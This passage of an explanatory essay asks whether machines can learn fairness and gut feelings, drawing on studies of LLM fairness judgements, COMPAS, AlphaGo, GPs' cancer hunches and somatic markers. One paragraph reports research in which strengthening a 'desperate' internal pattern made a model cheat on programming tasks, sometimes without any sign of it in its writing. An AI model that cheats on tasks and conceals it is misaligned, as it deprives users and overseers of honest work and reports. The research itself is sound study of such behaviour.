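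Often no division meets either standard. If two people have a single diamond to divide and can't sell it, whoever goes without will envy the other. Mathematicians therefore also use weaker definitions:

- Envy-free up to one item: you would stop envying the other person if you ignored one of his items. Without the silver brick, the other pirate's share is worth only 70 to you, so your division passes.
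- Proportional up to one item: you would have your 1/n if you received one more item. This can be very weak. With the treasure map alone, worth 20, you would still pass, since adding the trophy would bring you to 63.
- Maximin share: you get at least as much as you could guarantee yourself by sorting the items into n piles and taking the worst pile. For this treasure the figure is 55, so a share worth 57 would pass although it is less than a quarter.

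People can always achieve the first of these by taking turns to choose. Someone who chooses before you may do better in every round, but if you ignore his first choice, you make each of your choices before his next one, so you have no reason to envy him.

When there are only ten items, a short program can check any of these definitions. If everyone used the same one, a machine could learn fairness in this narrow sense quite easily. But none of the definitions includes merit or need, so under all of them it makes no difference that one child baked the cake and another missed lunch.

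### People and models on the same divisions

Han and colleagues took their human answers from a 2024 study of 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada. Each person answered ten questions about divisions like the pirates'. Some saw only their own share, others saw everyone's, and some also saw how the other pirates valued the shares. Some were asked whether they found their share acceptable. Others could swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted a refusal as a judgement that the share was fair. Han and colleagues gave every model each person's questions in the same order, keeping the model's earlier answers in view.

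Phi-4, a small open model with 14 billion parameters, matched the most individual answers, at 67.4%. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model, matched 60.9%, and DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, matched the fewest, at 55.1%. Greater size and more reasoning did not bring the models' answers closer to people's. The models agreed with people most when the share was very small or very large, which is also when people agreed most with one another.

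The models that reasoned most tended to be much stricter than people. The table shows the percentage of shares that people and three of the models accepted. In the proportional-up-to-one-item and maximin rows, the person judging the share valued it at less than a quarter of the total. In the last row, that person envied someone.

| Standard the division met | People | DeepSeek-70B | Phi-4 | GPT-5.6-Terra |
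|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81 | 82 | 97 | 100 |
| Proportional | 66 | 58 | 64 | 47 |
| Proportional up to one item | 48 | 42 | 21 | 1 |
| Maximin share | 46 | 42 | 19 | 1 |
| Envy-free up to one item | 39 | 34 | 22 | 4 |

People and models ranked the standards in much the same order, with envy-free divisions first, proportional ones next and the three weaker kinds roughly tied. But people's acceptance fell gradually, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free division and almost none that met only a weaker standard. The general pattern held when the story involved siblings, competitors or refugees instead of pirates.

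DeepSeek-70B accepted each kind of division nearly as often as people did, yet it matched only 62.8% of individual answers. Two judges who each accept half of all divisions at random will have the same acceptance rate but agree only half the time. A model can therefore match how often people call things fair without having learned which things those are.

Three of the models wrote out their reasoning, which another model classified. When a model saw only its own share, it usually checked whether it had at least a quarter. When it could swap, it mostly considered how much it would gain, unless the division was already envy-free. The models may have treated the swap as a question about profit rather than fairness. People may have done the same, since someone who thinks her share is fair might still be glad to have a better one.

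The word "acceptable" raises a similar doubt, since a person can accept a share that she considers unfair. In a separate test, the models gave fewer favourable answers when the researchers replaced "acceptable" with "fair". The models may have seemed strict partly because they treated "acceptable" as if it meant "fair". The study is better evidence of how people and models respond to divisions than of what either would call unfair.

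### How much disagreement limits the score

If people disagree, even a perfect model can't match all of them. When a fraction q of people call a share fair, the best single guess matches

max(q, 1 − q)

of their answers. If 70% call it fair, no model that must give everyone the same answer can match more than 70%.

Han and colleagues estimated this ceiling by choosing the most common human answer to each question, which matched 81.4% of the 310 answers in a test set. The models' scores of 55% to 67% come from all 1,500 answers, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models could have done better.

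The ceiling is probably too high, though. Only about four people answered each question in the test set, so the most common answer partly reflects chance. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, the most common answer would still have matched about 69% of the four answers on average. Predicting what a fifth person would say is harder than choosing an answer after seeing what the four said.

A simpler comparison also suggests that disagreement is not the models' main problem. Among people who could see every share, 73% of answers to the question about acceptability were "yes", and 69% of those with the chance to swap did so. A program that always answered "yes" to the first question and always swapped would match about 71% of these answers, if a swap with any pirate counts. That is higher than any model's overall score. The models missed a regular tendency, shared by most people, to accept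 a modest share when asked about it directly.

The team then tried to teach this by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples. They trained Phi-4 and Gemma 3, another open model, on 1,190 of the human answers and tested both models on different divisions. Phi-4's score rose from 46.0% to 72.8%. But when the team showed it every share and asked whether its own was acceptable, it now answered "yes" every time. It had learned the most common answer rather than how people's answers vary with the division. Gemma 3's score fell from 55.7% to 49.7%.

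Fine-tuning might still be able to teach people's sense of fairness, since 1,190 answers is very few, and the researchers draw their conclusion only for the data available today. Rewarding a model for matching single answers also encourages this kind of shortcut. Suppose 70% of people accept a certain share. A model that is 99% sure of "yes" and one that puts "yes" at 70% will both choose "yes" and get the same accuracy. But their average −log p differs. It is about 1.39 for the first and 0.61 for the second, and lower is better.

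Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness. In the version where people could see how everyone valued each share, they took less than half of their chances to make a swap that left neither side worse off, while every model took at least 80%. People also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off in 17% of the cases where one was possible, which most models never did. Generosity could explain those swaps, but not the refusal of swaps that would harm no one, so some people may have misread a long list of numbers.

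### Paying to punish an unfair split

People also show what they consider unfair by what they will give up to oppose it. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which one player divides 30 points between himself and another. An observer with 10 points can then reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The number of points she must give up to do this varies from 0 to 9, and she gains nothing in return. The study compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 simulated participants, which the researchers created by giving four language models different personas.

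People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models punished far more often overall. Their punishment rate jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high up to 20:10. They seemed to follow a rule that an equal split is fair and anything else deserves punishment. Cost generally affected them less than it affected people. For GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, a higher cost increased punishment. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, were more sensitive to cost than the others and closer to people.

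This resembles how GPT-5.6-Terra treated the pirates' shares, although the games and models are different. In both studies, people tolerate small departures from a standard, and models often do not. One possible explanation is that people write more about what fairness requires than about the small injustices they accept, such as getting 14 points instead of 15.

A simpler explanation for the difference in sensitivity to losing points may be that a model has no use for them, so it loses nothing by giving them up. It has to imitate someone who would mind the loss, and doing this poorly doesn't necessarily mean that it misunderstands unfairness.

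The team also asked the participants to rate how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, and how aroused, after seeing the split. Giving these ratings made people more likely to punish, and the increase was larger in three of the four models. Liu and colleagues describe this as evidence that emotion guides the models' moral decisions. But once a model has written that it feels very bad about a split, that rating becomes part of the text it continues, and punishment is the likely continuation. The result shows that the models have learned how anger and punishment go together in people, but not that the models were angry.

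### A conflict that no data can remove

People sometimes disagree about fairness because they have different information or have not thought a case through. More data might help with that, but it cannot help when two reasonable demands of fairness are mathematically incompatible.

The best-known example comes from US courts, some of which use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that one such program, COMPAS, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk much more often than white ones. The company behind it replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, which is also a sensible standard of equal treatment.

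The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that such a program usually can't satisfy both. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk label who go on to reoffend. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly labels. These four quantities always satisfy

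FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group 500 people reoffend, and in the second 200 do.

In the first group, the program correctly labels 400 of the 500 reoffenders as high-risk. Since 80% of its high-risk labels are correct, it must have labelled 500 people in total, 100 of them wrongly, which is 20% of the 500 who did not reoffend. In the second group, it correctly labels 160 of the 200 reoffenders, so it must have labelled 200 people in total, 40 of them wrongly, which is 5% of the 800 who did not reoffend. Someone who did not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group as in the second, although the label is equally reliable in both.

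The designers could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 5% and keep the labels equally reliable, but by the formula, the program would then miss 80% of reoffenders in that group (an FNR of 0.8), compared with 20% in the second. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes some mistakes, equalising PPV and FNR makes the false-positive rates unequal. A larger dataset might reduce the number of mistakes, but the formula would still apply.

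A judge working without a computer would also have to choose between these kinds of equality, so the conflict between them doesn't show that machines in particular cannot learn fairness. A machine can learn all of the definitions, work out when they conflict and predict who will object to each choice. But the data can't give it a reason to prefer one definition unless someone has already said what matters most.

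### Learning a distribution of views

Despite these conflicts, a machine may still have a concept to learn, because "fair" need not name a single rule that settles every case. If it had to, people would not have the concept either. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described some concepts, including democracy and social justice, as essentially contested, meaning that people who share them keep arguing about how to apply them, and that the arguing is part of how they use them. Two children can quarrel over whether the baker deserves more cake only because they both understand what "fair" means.

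A distribution of views is a better target for learning than a single verdict because it would describe the concept more accurately. The machine would predict, for example, that 60% of a certain population would call a division fair and 40% would call it unfair. Fraser and colleagues doubt that this would tell a machine how to act, and they are right that a percentage does not settle what anyone ought to do.

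Someone who understands fairness knows much more than these percentages. If 40% of people object to equal pay for unequal work, she can explain why and say what else they are likely to object to. For example, someone who thinks the baker deserves more cake will probably also think the best salesman deserves a bigger bonus. A machine that has learned the competing ideas of fairness should be able to infer which one a person favours from a few of her judgments, then predict her judgments on other cases.

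This works only if people's differences are stable. The pirate study offers a little evidence on this. Han and colleagues attribute between 3% and 29% of the variation in people's answers to lasting differences between individuals, depending on the version of the question, so much of the variation comes from how the treasure was divided and from chance. But the questions gave people few ways to express different ideas of fairness, since no one had earned the treasure or needed it more than the others.

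A better experiment would ask a few hundred people how to divide things fairly when work, need and earlier promises are involved, then ask them again a month later. Disagreements that persisted would be real differences of view, and changed answers would show how much was noise. The researchers could then give a model 20 of each person's verdicts and have it predict the rest, including some on subjects the 20 didn't cover, such as queues or elections. Other people would make the same predictions, and their accuracy would be a fairer standard for the model than a perfect score or the score from always guessing the most common answer.

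The researchers should also change one fact at a time. If they added that Ann baked the cake, a good model would predict that people who care about merit would see her bigger slice as fairer, and that people who care only about equality would not. If a model could do this about as well as people can, it would be hard to argue that disagreement makes fairness unlearnable. Predicting only the overall percentages would not be enough, because a model could do that just by learning how common each opinion is.

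Talat and colleagues would still object that even a perfect model of people's opinions leaves out how those opinions change. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, such a model would have predicted that acceptance. The few who called slavery unjust understood the word. They extended to enslaved people the ideas of fairness that their neighbours already applied to one another.

To make that argument, a model would have had to learn people's usual reasons for calling things unfair as well as their verdicts. It might then have been able to make the argument, because those reasons also applied to slavery. Researchers could test this on a smaller scale by training a model on text from before a past change in opinion and checking whether it can produce the arguments that later persuaded people. The text would have to exclude writing by the people who first made those arguments, since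 otherwise the model might only be repeating them.

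## Gut feeling: expert intuition and the bodily sense

A nurse who feels sure that a patient is getting worse usually finds out within a few days whether she was right. This makes her judgement easier to test than a verdict about fairness, which people can still dispute after all the facts are known. But nobody else can check the tightening in her stomach that comes with the judgement, and it may not have helped her reach it.

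### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, who worked in both psychology and artificial intelligence, thought that in expert judgement of this kind, a cue in the situation calls up information the expert has stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in 1992. On his account, a nurse sees that a baby is ill in much the same way as a small child recognises a dog. Both rely on cues they could not list.

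In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein use Simon's definition to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. To their surprise, they mostly agreed. For intuition to be trustworthy, the environment has to be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a wider consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

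A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, so a commander who has seen many fires may well be right when he feels he should get his crew out. Share prices are harder to judge by feel, because traders will already have acted on any public information that predicts them. A trader can still feel strongly about a share, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

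They also describe a 1993 study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew, but the researchers took them back through particular cases and drew out a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a course for new staff.

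A machine that learns from examples needs almost the same conditions as the nurses: a regular environment, so that some rule connects the cues with the outcome, and feedback, so that the examples have labels. Misleading feedback will cause both people and machines to learn the wrong thing. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he gave them the disease. A network trained on his records would have learned to treat his hunches as highly accurate predictions.

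Machines have an advantage over people when cues are weak, because they apply the cues consistently. Suppose one answer on a questionnaire correctly predicts 60% of the time whether a patient will return to hospital. Someone who follows it in four cases out of five, and predicts the opposite in the fifth, will be right only 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). In 2000 William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical ones, such as those made by a formula. The mechanical judgements were better in about half the studies and worse in only eight.

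A formula can even be more accurate than the expert it copies. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality test. He fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each clinician's answers, then tested both the formula and the clinician on new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate, apparently because it applied the clinician's weights consistently. But the test's designers had already chosen the 11 scores, so the formula resembles the complaint program with hand-coded features, and the study leaves open whether a machine could find the cues itself.

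### Learning Go from the stones

The board game Go is a good test case because its rules are simple but strong players rely heavily on feel. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer could follow every possibility to the end. A strong player may see at a glance that White is ahead, or that a move has the right shape, without being able to say why.

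AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) lists 48 numbers that the program received for each point on the board. Some recorded only where the stones were and how recently the players had placed them. Others were hand-coded features, including the number of liberties a group of stones had (the empty points next to it, which it needs to avoid capture), the number of stones a move would capture, and whether a ladder (a chase that can run across the board) would succeed.

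DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network, which suggests moves, on 160,000 games played by strong amateurs until it could predict 57% of their moves. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind used the stronger network to produce over 30 million new games, took one position from each, and trained a value network to predict the winner from that position.

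The value network does the job of a player's sense of who is ahead. It takes in a position and returns a single number v, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, without giving any reasons. Training makes the average of

(z − v)²

as small as possible, where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if she lost. Suppose players win 80% of the games that reach positions like this one. The average error is then smallest when v is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1), or 0.6. So v comes to reflect the chances of winning, although nobody has told the network which patterns of stones are strong.

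DeepMind first trained the value network on every position in the human games, but it memorised who had won each game. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on positions it had not seen. Training it instead on one position from each of the new games nearly closed the gap, with errors of 0.226 and 0.234. The network could then evaluate a position almost as accurately as playing the game out many times with the strong policy network, using 15,000 times less computation. AlphaGo with the value network won 95% of its games against a version without it.

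The hand-coded features helped the policy network win games, though they barely improved its predictions of human moves. Of two networks of the same size, one received all 48 numbers and predicted 55.4% of the human moves. The other received only the stones and the recent moves and predicted 54.7%, but it won only 30% of its games against the first.

In 2017 DeepMind removed both these features and the human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a new program, AlphaGo Zero, 17 numbers for each point on the board. These recorded whether each player had a stone there, now and at the seven previous turns, and which colour was to play. The program began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Before each move it searched ahead, using the network's estimates to choose which continuations to explore. Training then moved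 the network's estimates of good moves closer to what the search had found, and its v closer to the result of the game, so that the next search was better.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the hand-coded features. A closer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. Master had the same network design and learning method as Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-coded features. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. The match shows that a program can play better than any person without human games or hand-coded features, but it doesn't show whether Master's features, its human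 games or something else made it weaker.

DeepMind gave Zero the rules and scoring of Go, a network design suited to a grid, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. None of this indicates which moves are good. Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, then came to choose some previously unknown ones over them. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but Zero learned them only much later in its training. Ladders were among the features that AlphaGo's designers had coded by hand, which probably saved the earlier program some learning.

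Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. A machine can therefore have better intuitions than experts without sharing theirs. In Go this is an improvement, because the result of the game shows which judgments were better. If a system's verdicts about fairness differed from everyone's, there would be no such result to test them against.

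AlphaGo Zero's network played well on its own, but much better when a search checked its moves by looking ahead. When the network played the move to which it gave the highest probability, it had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the program that beat the European champion. With search, the rating rose to 5,185. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Klein's fire commanders checked their intuitions in a similar way. They usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem.

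Go suits machine learning unusually well because its rules never change and every game has a clear result. AlphaGo Zero also needed far more practice than a person could get. It played 4.9 million games, which would take someone playing five a day nearly 2,700 years.

A network needs less practice when its designers know the laws behind a task and can use them to calculate feedback. Peng and Zhu (2025), in *Developing Artificial Mechanics Intuitions from Extremely Small Data*, trained a tiny network to guess the curve down which a ball would roll fastest between two points. It practised on three cases, with height differences of 30, 50 and 70, and could then guess well for differences of up to 100. The researchers used the laws of motion to calculate the ball's travel time, which served as the training error, so the network did not learn the physics from the three cases. Doctors have no such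 formula for telling from a patient's appearance whether she has cancer.

### Doctors' hunches about cancer

Doctors often get poor feedback. A general practitioner (GP), or family doctor, may send a patient home and never hear that a hospital found a tumour a year later. Even so, GPs' gut feelings seem to be informative. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, combined four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about 4.2 times as high when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling, though the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 7.9).

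In a Norwegian study, 58 of the 1,515 patients about whom a GP had a gut feeling turned out to have cancer, compared with 24 of the 3,854 others. The odds of cancer were therefore 6.35 times as high when a GP had a gut feeling. GPs had a gut feeling about 58 of the 82 patients with cancer, but about 96% of their gut feelings were false alarms because cancer is rare among people who visit a GP.

The lowest of the four ratios, 1.94, comes from a study of Danish patients whom GPs had already referred for serious but vague symptoms. Of the patients whose GP had recorded a gut feeling, 24% had cancer, compared with 14% of the others. The ratio is probably lower because the GPs were already worried about every patient in the study. When Friedemann Smith and colleagues left this study out, the other three agreed closely, with a combined ratio of 5.4.

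The figures may still exaggerate how good the hunches are, because the hunches may have influenced the results, in a milder version of what happened on the typhoid ward. In the Norwegian study, doctors investigated 89.5% of the patients about whom they had a gut feeling and only 30.6% of the rest. Some cancers among the rest may therefore have gone unnoticed until after the study ended. A machine trained on the same diagnoses would have the same problem, since it would learn whom doctors had investigated as well as who had cancer.

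Kahneman and Klein would expect experience to help, and it seems to. In a Dutch study, when GPs with more than 15 years' experience referred patients on a gut feeling, 43% of those patients were diagnosed with cancer within three months, compared with 26% for less experienced GPs. But more experienced doctors may wait for a stronger feeling before they refer anyone, which would also raise the share diagnosed with cancer.

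Gut feelings are also very common. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, a Spanish study of 155 GPs and 1,487 patients, found that doctors had one in 97% of consultations. In 75% it was a sense of reassurance and in 22% a sense of alarm. The study then tracked new diagnoses of cancer and other serious diseases. At two months, the sense of alarm had a sensitivity of 59%, so doctors had felt no alarm about roughly four in ten of the patients who were diagnosed.

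### What a hunch adds to the record

These figures don't show whether a machine could replace the hunch. A doctor may be weighing what is in the patient's record better than a formula does, and a machine trained on records could reproduce that. But she may instead be responding to something the record leaves out, which the machine could not reproduce.

Write x for everything in the record, h for whether the doctor has a hunch, and y for whether the patient has cancer. The hunch adds something to the record if

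P(y | x, h) ≠ P(y | x)

Imagine 1,000 patients with identical records, all tired and slightly anaemic, of whom 20 have cancer. Suppose doctors have a hunch about 100 of them, and 10 of those 100 have cancer. The risk is 10% with a hunch and about 1.1% without one (10 out of 900). No program could separate these patients by their records, so the doctors must have noticed something the records left out.

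In another group, the doctors might have hunches mainly about patients who have lost weight and whose blood counts have drifted over several years. If the record contains both facts, a good enough model would already give these patients a higher risk, and the hunch would add nothing. A poor model would miss the pattern, so the hunch would seem to add information. Researchers could test whether the hunches depend on anything outside the records by training better and better models on them. If the hunch gradually stopped improving the predictions, the doctors had been weighing recorded information, but if it kept helping however good the model became, they had probably seen something that wasn't in the record. Researchers could also show other doctors only the records and see how accurate their hunches were.

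The review suggests that GPs do both. The symptom that most often prompted a gut feeling was unintentional weight loss, which a record can easily include. But doctors also mentioned a patient's colour, the way he sat or spoke, and how different he looked from usual. These cues depend on knowing the patient, and doctors seldom write them down. Some also leave the gut feeling out of the referral letter. Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues note in *GPs’ use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk* (2021) that a gut feeling does not count as a legitimate reason for a cancer referral. Doctors' hunches are therefore harder for a machine to learn from, because the data often omits both the hunch and the cue that prompted it.

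Hunches can still show in what people do. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may check the patient's blood pressure more often than scheduled or write an extra note at night. Sarah Rossetti and colleagues built a warning system, CONCERN, that looks for such patterns in nurses' records. In their 2025 trial in *Nature Medicine*, which covered more than 60,000 hospital stays, the risk of death was about 36% lower on wards that used the system. This is strong evidence that the nurses' concern contained useful information and that a machine could recover some of it. But the system learned to detect when nurses were worried, and it would have much less information if they stopped making their extra checks.

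Cameras and microphones could capture some of what GPs now notice but don't record, such as a change in a patient's colour or a slower walk. If a model using these recordings predicted diagnoses as well as experienced doctors, and adding their hunches no longer improved its predictions, it would serve the same purpose in diagnosis as a gut feeling. To test this fairly, researchers would need to collect the hunches and the predictions before anyone knew the diagnosis, then investigate all the patients equally thoroughly.

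### Whether the body helps

Some GPs in the review described a gut feeling as a lurch of the stomach, or as hairs standing up on the back of the neck. The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks such sensations help people decide. According to his somatic-marker hypothesis, when a choice turns out badly, the brain links that kind of situation with the bodily state the outcome caused. When a similar option comes up, the brain brings back some of that state, and the person steers away from the option, sometimes before she has reasoned about it.

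The best-known evidence is a card game, the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994. Players draw cards from four decks. In two of the decks, every card pays $100, but every ten cards also include losses totaling $1,250, for a net loss of $250. In the other two, every card pays $50 and every ten cards include losses totaling $250, for a net gain of $250. Most healthy people gradually move to the decks with the smaller payments. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that Damasio connects with somatic markers, tend to stay with the losing decks.

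In 1997 the team measured how much players sweated before each choice. Healthy players started to sweat more before drawing from the losing decks, and started to avoid those decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. Patients never developed this response. Some patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected in 2004 that the healthy players probably knew more than they had said. The 1997 team had asked broad questions about the game. Maia and McClelland asked detailed ones, such as what a player expected to win or lose from each deck, and found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better. If players already know this, their choices can be explained without an unconscious signal from the body. Bechara and colleagues replied that a somatic marker can guide someone who also knows which decks are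 better, and pointed to the patients who knew this and still chose badly. That is a fair reply, but it gives up the striking part of the original result, that players' bodies seemed to react to the bad decks before the players knew which ones were bad.

Another reason for doubt comes from people with spinal cord injuries, who feel much less of what happens in their bodies. In 2001 North and O'Carroll found that people with these injuries did about as well at the task as other people. Some signals from the body bypass the spinal cord, so the result isn't decisive. Damasio also allows that the brain can simulate a bodily state without producing it. But this makes the body less important to the decision, because the simulation happens in the brain.

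A very simple program can learn to avoid the losing decks. Let it keep a number V for each deck, starting at 0, and after each card change it by

V ← V + 0.1(r − V)

where r is what the card won or lost. Suppose nine cards from a losing deck pay $100 each, and the tenth pays $100 but also costs $1,250. V climbs to about 61 over the first nine cards, then drops to about −60. For a deck that pays $50 a card and costs $250 on the tenth, V reaches about 31 and ends at about 8. After ten cards from each, the program prefers the better deck. Like a somatic marker, V marks an option as good or bad on the basis of past results, and it can influence the choice without any reasoning about the decks. AlphaGo's value network does something similar for positions in Go.

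The program doesn't learn why losing money is bad. The programmer decided that V should go down after a loss, just as DeepMind chose winning as AlphaGo's goal. People get some of their sense of what is bad from their bodies, since hunger and pain are unpleasant without any teaching. A machine that learns to avoid bad outcomes still needs someone to define them, at least at the start. For a task such as detecting cancer, this is hardly a problem, because everyone agrees which outcome is bad.

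### What text conveys about bodily feelings

AlphaGo's value network can serve the same function as a hunch, but it can't apply the concept of a gut feeling. Language models are trained on many descriptions of gut feelings, but text may convey some parts of a concept better than others.

Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by having language models rate about 4,400 English words on scales people had used in two earlier surveys. In one, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or familiar they were. In the other, about 3,500 people rated how strongly they experienced each thing through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body. The models' ratings agreed best with people's on the non-sensory scales, less well on the sensory scales, and least on the movement scales. Models also trained on images came closer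 to people's ratings on scales related to vision.

One of the sensory scales covered sensations inside the body, so the study is directly relevant to gut feelings. The overall pattern fits the idea that people leave much of their bodily experience out of what they write. But the improvement from images suggests that a lack of data explains at least part of the gap. Training on recordings of people's heartbeats, breathing and movements might narrow it further, though the system would still have no body of its own. The models, including GPT-4, are several generations old, and the size of the gap may have changed since.

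A system that rated bodily words exactly as people do might still not share their experience. People born blind know a good deal about colour from conversation. In 2021 Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind people explain why things have the colours they do much as sighted people do. They have most of the concept of colour without the sensation, and a language model might likewise have most of the concept of a gut feeling without having the feeling.

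Recent work has also found states inside language models that resemble emotions in function. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 different emotions and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. The "afraid" pattern also grew stronger when a user described taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve honestly, sometimes with no sign of desperation in what it wrote.

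This is better evidence than the self-ratings in Liu and colleagues' punishment game, because here the researchers changed the model's internal activity and its behaviour changed with it. A state that affects a choice without appearing in the stated reasons is somewhat like a hunch. However, the directions came from stories about characters, so the model may be using what it has learned about how frightened or desperate people behave. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

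### What a system without a body may lack

A good test of whether a model can apply the concept of a gut feeling would use stories that differ in one detail. In the original story, a nurse feels uneasy about a patient whose readings are normal, and asks a doctor to look at him. In three other versions, she is uneasy because she has just seen an alarming blood result, she is uneasy because she has quarrelled with her husband, or her stomach is tight because she has skipped lunch. Most people would say she has a gut feeling about the patient only in the original story. They would also expect her to have trouble explaining her unease to the doctor, and to trust the feeling more after 20 years on the ward than in her first week.

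If a language model made these distinctions as well as people do, including in unfamiliar settings, it could apply the concept without a body. If it failed mainly when a story depended on what a sensation was like, such as the difference between dread and indigestion, that would be evidence that text leaves something out. Researchers could then give the model recordings from people's bodies. If the errors went away, the model had lacked information that data could supply.

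A machine could have sensors for its own temperature, battery charge and damage, and could learn to avoid actions that had led to harmful readings. It would then have something like Damasio's somatic markers, the bodily signals that he argues guide decisions. Researchers could test whether the readings improved its decisions by switching the sensors off. But a drop in performance would show only that the machine had been using the readings, so Damasio's critics and supporters would still disagree about whether it had felt anything.

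## Whether a concept that has been learned is also understood

DeepMind's engineers built a network that judges Go positions better than any champion, but they could not tell from its parameters why it judged a position as it did. Someone who trained a network to judge fairness as well as people do might be equally unable to explain its judgments. The claim that such concepts are complex but not beyond science implies both that they can be computed and that people could come to understand them. A working network would show that fairness can be computed, but it might not bring people any closer to understanding it.

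### Prediction and explanation

The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that predicting something accurately is different from understanding it. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, he complained that people who apply statistics to language use a notion of success that is new to science because it "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He had made the same point in a 2010 lecture, excerpted in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*. Nobody, he said, would study how bees communicate by using a huge library of videotaped swarms to predict what the bees will do next; scientists instead run contrived experiments that leave out most of what happens in nature.

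The same complaint applies to a network trained on people's verdicts about fairness. It might correctly predict that most people will object when night staff earn less than day staff, but anyone who looked in the network for the reason would find only millions of numbers.

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied to Chomsky in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agrees that engineering success is not the goal of science, but counts it as evidence that a model has got something right. He also agrees that nobody can understand billions of parameters by reading them one at a time, but thinks people can still learn from where a model succeeds and fails, and from how it improves with more data.

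One of Norvig's examples is the spelling rule "I before E except after C", which looks like an explanation but is partly wrong. Using counts from a trillion words of English text, he found that the rule gives the right order about 75% of the time. Leaving out "except after C" raises this to 79%, because CIE, as in "science" and "society", is nearly three times as common as CEI. A table of probabilities for every four-letter sequence could be far more accurate, but Norvig accepts that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works. For that, a model would need to include sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from.

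As another example, if n Supreme Court justices all shake hands with one another, there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table of the answers for zero to nine justices is just as accurate for the present court. But the formula also gives the answer, 45, if Congress adds a tenth justice, and there is a reason it works: each justice shakes n − 1 hands, and adding these up counts every handshake twice. A network that generalises is better than the table because it can handle new cases, but it lacks a reason that someone else could follow.

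A linguist who took Chomsky's courses agrees in the Language Log post that explanation is the main aim of science, but thinks Chomsky is wrong about bees. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bee communication, began that work because a distinguished scientist had concluded from laboratory experiments that bees were colour-blind. Von Frisch had watched bees react to bright flowers and did not believe it. The linguist argues that the main problem for bee science in the mid-20th century was too little data. A commenter adds that Johannes Kepler found his laws of planetary motion in Tycho Brahe's records, and that Isaac Newton explained them later.

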